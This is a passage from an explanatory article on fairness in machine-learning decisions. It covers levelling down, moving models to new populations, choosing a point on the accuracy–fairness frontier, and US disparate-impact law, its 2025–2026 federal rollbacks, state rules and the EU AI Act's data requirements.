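When places are limited, helping the worse-off group as much as possible leads to equality. Goethals and colleagues prove this for any harm that falls whenever a group gets another place, as the share of ill patients missed normally does. As long as one group is better off, moving one of its places to the other group reduces the harm to the worse-off group. Equalizing recall in this setting therefore helps the worse-off group, whereas leaving places empty to equalize recall would be levelling down.

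Philosophers debated levelling down long before it became an issue in machine learning. The best-known objection, associated with Derek Parfit, targets the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people can see and others are partly blind, this view implies that making everyone completely blind would be better in one way. Critics find this absurd because nobody would benefit.

One reply is that most egalitarians also care about how well people's lives go, so they can say that universal blindness would be better in one respect but far worse overall. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, resists the objection by rejecting the idea it relies on, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Other philosophers avoid the problem by giving extra weight to benefits for the worse off, instead of valuing equality itself. Their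 view never favours a change that benefits nobody.

Even if equality has some value in itself, a hospital would still need to show that this value outweighs the missed diagnoses. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that wider social benefits could justify levelling down, but they argue that developers don't collect the evidence to show this.

Changing the fairness rule doesn't always make it possible to equalize groups without making one worse off. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers a rule that requires equal shares of each group to reach a decent standard, which a designer could satisfy by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which would rule out such levelling down. In the invented hospital, however, no algorithm could satisfy both requirements. Red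 patients' error can't go below 27%, so equality would require raising Blue patients' error from 10% to at least 27%.

Some people accept a worse outcome for everyone in exchange for equality, as in the experiment on payoffs that Liang and colleagues cite. More people may be willing to give up some total benefit for a fairer distribution. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that pays for rides to court so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents lived further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the plan with the highest attendance got 730 additional people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Splitting the rides equally got 710 additional people to court. The team then asked 144 Americans to choose a plan for a similar city, and only 19% chose the one with the highest attendance. The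 most popular choice was an equal split. Black residents gain from the equal split, so this result doesn't show support for levelling down.

### Moving to a new population

Thresholds that equalise recall in one population may not do so in another. In Dutta and colleagues' exam example, a cut-off of 2 rejects 2.3% of the positive cases in each group. If the disadvantaged group's positive cases average 3 instead of 4 in a new town, the same cut-off rejects 15.9% of them. A change in the base rate alone wouldn't affect equal opportunity, because recall depends only on the positive cases, but it would change how many people in each group score above the cut-off, and so could break demographic parity.

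When the groups' shares of the population change and nothing else does, a given model's error in each group stays the same, but the measured loss of accuracy from fairness can be badly wrong. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that a fairness constraint can then seem to improve accuracy. The blood marker example, where the best slope is 2 for Blue patients and 1 for Red patients, shows how this happens. Suppose severity is equally noisy in both groups, and Red patients make up 10% of the training records but 30% of the patients at a new hospital.

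| Model | Slope | Error above the noise at the new hospital | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate for the training records | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Most accurate for the new hospital | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Most accurate with a gap of at most 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.22 | 0.2 |

Fairness raises the error by 0.01, which is the difference between the fair model and the second model, where Red patients' weight equals their real share. The fair model seems to lower the error by 0.03 compared with the first model, but most of that improvement comes from giving Red patients a weight closer to their real share.

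Asiaee and Aryan therefore advise correcting the groups' weights before measuring the cost. If there are few Red records, giving them the full 30% weight makes the model too sensitive to chance patterns in them. The team instead uses a weight between Red's share of the training data and its real share, chosen by testing several values on held-out data. The method assumes that the features predict outcomes within each group in the same way at both hospitals.

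*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) tests another common repair, which gives a small group more influence by reweighting its records, copying them or generating synthetic ones. None of these methods adds information about real patients. In simulations where the features predicted outcomes the same way in both groups, the methods only added noise. Where the features predicted outcomes differently, reweighting, copying and a simple method that blends existing records helped the model rank the smaller group's members more accurately. A neural network that generated synthetic records had much less effect.

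Kumar and Rose then trained models to predict deaths among heart failure patients, using records from a Boston hospital and from Stanford, and tested them on later Stanford patients. They conclude that the effect on fairness depends on the model type and on how closely new patients resemble those in the training data. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined predictions of prolonged opioid use among patients at Stanford and in the US veterans' health system. It concludes that differences in populations and outcome rates can distort decision thresholds and lead to unequal benefits.

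Developers don't often check for such problems. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Only 27 tested a model at a centre that hadn't supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and none reported testing a fairness repair prospectively, on new patients. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that a repair that works on the developer's own test data may not work at other institutions. Even a repair that works on another hospital's past records may fail in use, because patient populations change over time.

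The evidence from the four public programmes is more encouraging, since thresholds set on one cohort still reduced disparities in the next. But both cohorts in each test came from the same programme and place, so the results are weak evidence of whether the Kansas thresholds would work in another county. A hospital that adopts someone else's model should measure each group's errors on its own patients and reset the thresholds if necessary. This requires recorded outcomes for enough patients in every group, which may be hard to get for the smallest groups.

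## Choosing a point on the frontier in law and oversight

After a hospital has repaired what it can in its data and model, it must still choose a point on the frontier. The frontier excludes wasteful options, such as the invented hospital's algorithm A, which makes more mistakes on Red patients than algorithm B without helping anyone else. Choosing among the rest requires judging whose errors matter most, because each remaining option beats every other on at least one measure.

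### Three people, three choices

Take the hospital with four kinds of record again, and suppose that 70% of its patients are Blue.

| Decisions reversed | Blue error | Red error | Total error | Larger error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.160 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| First | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.156 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| First and second | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| First, second and third | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.220 | 0.22 | 0 |

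Liang and colleagues call someone who minimises total error a utilitarian. In this example, a utilitarian reverses only the first decision. A Rawlsian, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the error of the worse-off group and reverses two decisions. An egalitarian minimises the gap between the groups' error rates and reverses three, although this is worse for both groups than reversing two.

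The utilitarian's choice depends on the sizes of the groups. If 90% of patients were Blue, she would reverse nothing and leave Red patients with an error of 0.30. The other two would choose as before.

The Rawlsian and the egalitarian disagree only when the inputs are group-skewed. With balanced inputs, the frontier crosses the line of equal errors at a point where the worse-off group's error is also as low as possible. If the hospital may use group membership, the worse-off group has its lowest error everywhere on the frontier, so the Rawlsian has no objection to the utilitarian's choice. Only someone who cares about the gap between the groups' errors has a reason to choose a different point.

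A hospital could also compromise by minimising total error with the gap capped at 0.10, which means reversing the second decision for a random third of the patients it affects. Another compromise is to rule out any option that is worse for both groups than another, then pick the remaining option with the smallest gap. Here, this leads to the same choice as the Rawlsian's and avoids levelling down.

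*From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) objects to the usual description of such choices as trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. A utilitarian counts every person equally, which is itself a view about fairness, so the paper describes a "fairness-fairness" trade-off. This argument is good when errors harm the people the algorithm judges, but weaker when they mostly cost the lender money.

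Gupta and colleagues recommend showing everyone involved the whole frontier before anyone chooses a fairness rule. They also warn against drawing it with the wrong measures. On German credit data, the lending rules with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity often did poorly when judged by the lender's profit and the applicants' welfare instead. A refused loan can hurt an applicant with few alternatives much more than one with many, but both refusals count the same in an error rate.

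### What the US public prefers

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between two algorithms. One ignored traits such as race and sex and was more accurate, but treated one group worse. The other equalised the impact on the groups but was less accurate.

In the first experiment, in August 2023, 1,975 adults each made 12 choices about lending, insurance and health care. They picked the equal-impact algorithm 53.5% of the time. The second experiment had 594 participants, covered only loans, and replaced percentages with counts, such as how many of every 100 qualified women the bank would wrongly turn down. The table shows the estimated chance of choosing the equal-impact algorithm.

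| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy loss of 2% | not tested | 83% |
| Accuracy loss of 5% | 65% | 68% |
| Accuracy loss of 10% | 56% | 38% |
| Accuracy loss of 15% | not tested | 15% |
| Accuracy loss of 20% | 39% | left out because of a misprint |
| Disparity of 4% (second) or 5% (first) | 47% | 29% |
| Disparity of 10% | 53% | 50% |
| Disparity of 20% | 61% | 73% |

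People responded to how much accuracy they had to give up for fairness and how much fairness they gained, both of which a frontier shows. In the first experiment, whether loans or treatments were scarce made no detectable difference.

Support for the fairer algorithm depended heavily on party. In the first experiment, the chance of choosing it was 66% for Democrats, 54% for independents and 33% for Republicans. But Democrats preferred the more accurate algorithm when the accuracy loss reached 20%, and Republicans were evenly split when it was only 5%. The choice may therefore be fairly uncontroversial where the frontier is flat, but it will divide people where the frontier is steep.

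The survey doesn't show support for levelling down. In the version with the widest disparity, the accurate algorithm wrongly refused 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the other wrongly refused 15% of each group. Women fared better under the second algorithm, so respondents didn't have to decide whether to make both groups worse off.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

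Disparate-impact law covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case about employment, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe three steps that are broadly the same for jobs, housing and credit:

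1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a disparate effect, such as a lower approval rate for Black applicants.
2. The defendant shows that the practice has a legitimate business justification.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparate effect.

A frontier could serve as evidence at the third step of a disparate-impact case. These cases usually compare selection rates, so the curve should plot demographic parity against the performance measure the business uses.

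The frontier for the lender with eight types of applicant runs from 76.25% accuracy with a gap of 25 points to 73.75% with no gap. If the lender's model is 74% accurate with a gap of 20 points, the frontier contains an equally accurate rule with a gap of 2.5 points. A model that is 75.25% accurate with a gap of 15 points is already on the frontier, so no equally accurate rule has a smaller gap. Giving up half a point of accuracy would still narrow that gap to 10 points.

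The law is unsettled on whether the lender must give up that half point. Black and colleagues report that some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, suggested in 2023 that "comparably effective" was enough. Courts also disagree about cost. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, an appeals court held that avoiding extra administrative expense doesn't justify a discriminatory practice, but other courts have rejected expensive alternatives.

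The plaintiff also has to show that the business could adopt the alternative. A curve estimated from outcome probabilities may prove that a better rule exists without supplying one, whereas the sample-splitting test described earlier produces a usable rule. This lender's curve also relies on separate thresholds for each group, which lawyers commonly read credit law as forbidding, so a court would need the group-blind curve.

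### Should companies have to search?

Black and colleagues argue that the business should have to look for alternatives before it uses a model with a disparate effect. They start from model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall while making different mistakes. A business that tunes only for accuracy will probably miss the ones with smaller disparities. It already tries many models during development, so comparing their selection rates adds little work. A plaintiff usually has neither the data nor the money to search for alternatives.

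They would put the duty in the second step. They argue that a business can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with less disparate effect. This has some precedent, since federal hiring guidelines from 1978 made a reasonable search for alternatives part of validating a test.

Their main example is Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic White applicants. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's features and adjusted its training settings. It counted a model as equivalent if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the performance of Upstart's model. Several of the equivalent models had smaller disparities.

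Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The two sides never agreed on how close in performance an alternative had to be. A frontier would have shown them how much fairness they could gain at each possible tolerance for lost performance, though it can't settle which tolerance is right.

The smallest gap measured across many models is partly luck, as is the highest accuracy, so an apparent reduction may vanish on new data. Suppose fifty models each approve about half of 1,000 applicants from each group, and all have a true gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points. The smallest measured gap could average as little as 5 points. Black and colleagues accept that a business must check any reduction on data it held back from the search.

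Searching for a model with less disparity costs little if it only means adding a disparity measure to routine tuning, but collecting new data costs more. Black and colleagues would require any step whose benefit to the business covers its cost, including adding new features, and would expect more effort where the disparity is larger. Some changes need only existing data. In tax auditing, for example, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had cheated, reduced the disparity.

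**Limits on using group membership.** A lender can't measure disparities without knowing or inferring applicants' groups, and Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits what group information it can collect. Some critics also see searching for a less discriminatory model as affirmative action. Black and colleagues answer that choosing between two group-blind models doesn't make any applicant's result depend on race. They concede that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. Many methods for tracing a frontier train models this way, so a business could face more legal risk from finding the best alternative than from finding one that is merely better.

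The claim that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model "almost always exists" is too strong as a prediction of what a search will achieve. Multiplicity guarantees that equally accurate models make different mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them usefully reduces disparity, and a model already near the frontier has little room to improve. A modest duty to search is still reasonable because the simplest searches take little effort. An estimated frontier would also help a business justify ending its search, since more searching has little chance of success once its model is close to the estimated limit.

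### Federal policy in late 2026

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* reports that by 2024 a range of federal and state regulators had told businesses to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Federal policy has since reversed. An April 2025 executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes that December, and other agencies followed in 2026.

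The largest change for lenders came on April 22, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The amended rule also bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special credit programmes. It took effect on July 21, according to the CFPB's notice. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau had never taken this position on disparate impact in the regulation's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule.

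The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second challenge.

A less noticed CFPB rule of May 1 cut the data that small-business lenders must report, dropping pricing, reasons for denial and detailed racial and ethnic categories. Outside researchers will find it harder to trace a frontier for those loans.

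For employers, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports three changes that the office wants:

- Courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related.
- Plaintiffs should have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors.
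- An alternative should have to be equally effective.

Under the last change, a plaintiff could never use the third step against a model on the frontier, even if a fairer model would be only slightly less accurate. The EEOC has submitted a proposal for White House review that would withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

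Other agencies have done much the same. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). For hospitals, the important change is a Department of Health and Human Services rule that ends the use of disparate impact under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

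Agencies can't repeal statutes, though. Title VII still makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse a less discriminatory alternative that serves its needs, and workers can sue without the government's help. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), written by a former chair of the EEOC, makes this argument about AI hiring tools. In housing, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims in 2015. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no passage like Title VII's, so the law on lending depends more on how the courts rule in the new cases.

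### State and city rules

Several states regulate automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. California employment regulations in force since October 2025 apply discrimination law to automated decision systems. California courts can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the related records for four years. A well-documented frontier would be useful evidence under such a rule, and having made no comparison could count against an employer.

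Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In 2025 legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable guide for businesses.

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits compare selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity, but employers don't have to publish how well the tools predict job performance. The published results therefore give only the fairness coordinate of a tool's point on the plot, so nobody can tell from them whether a better tool exists.

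### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the data directly. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the people and places the system is intended for. As far as possible, the data must also be complete and free of errors.

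Providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These rules let a provider measure a frontier across ethnic groups, but they would be a poor basis for separate thresholds, which need each person's ethnicity for as long as the system runs.

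As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as many medical devices, from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively, so the original dates may no longer hold. It also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems.

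Article 10 comes closest to requiring a developer to improve the data rather than the model. US disparate-impact law concerns the effect of a practice and lets the business decide how to change the practice. But Article 10 sets no minimum accuracy for each group, and representative data can still be uninformative. A hospital could have accurate, complete records from a representative mix of patients and still lack results from the blood test that would make Red patients' illness easier to predict. The duty to address gaps in the data may or may not cover a missing feature like that, depending on how it is interpreted.

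### What an auditor would need

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, event logs and appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems. Liu and colleagues warn that such documentation can leave out the outcomes that matter most, because a lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. An auditor who wants to check a frontier, and not just one model, would need more than a plot:

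- the outcome, the loss and the fairness measure, with the reasons for choosing them
- the number of people and of positive outcomes in each group, the share of missing entries and outcomes, and any checks on the labels
- how the developer learned or inferred each person's group, and whether the models could use it
- every model the developer tried, including those it rejected, with the settings and random seeds
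- results on data that played no part in the search, with margins of error
- the loss of performance the business would accept, fixed before it saw the results
- the point it chose, the alternatives it considered, and who made the decision

The auditor also needs access to the records, or a secure way to run tests on them, because an auditor can't detect a faulty label from a summary. Each entry should carry a date and a model version. Upstart's monitor spent most of two years on its search, and Upstart changed the model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.
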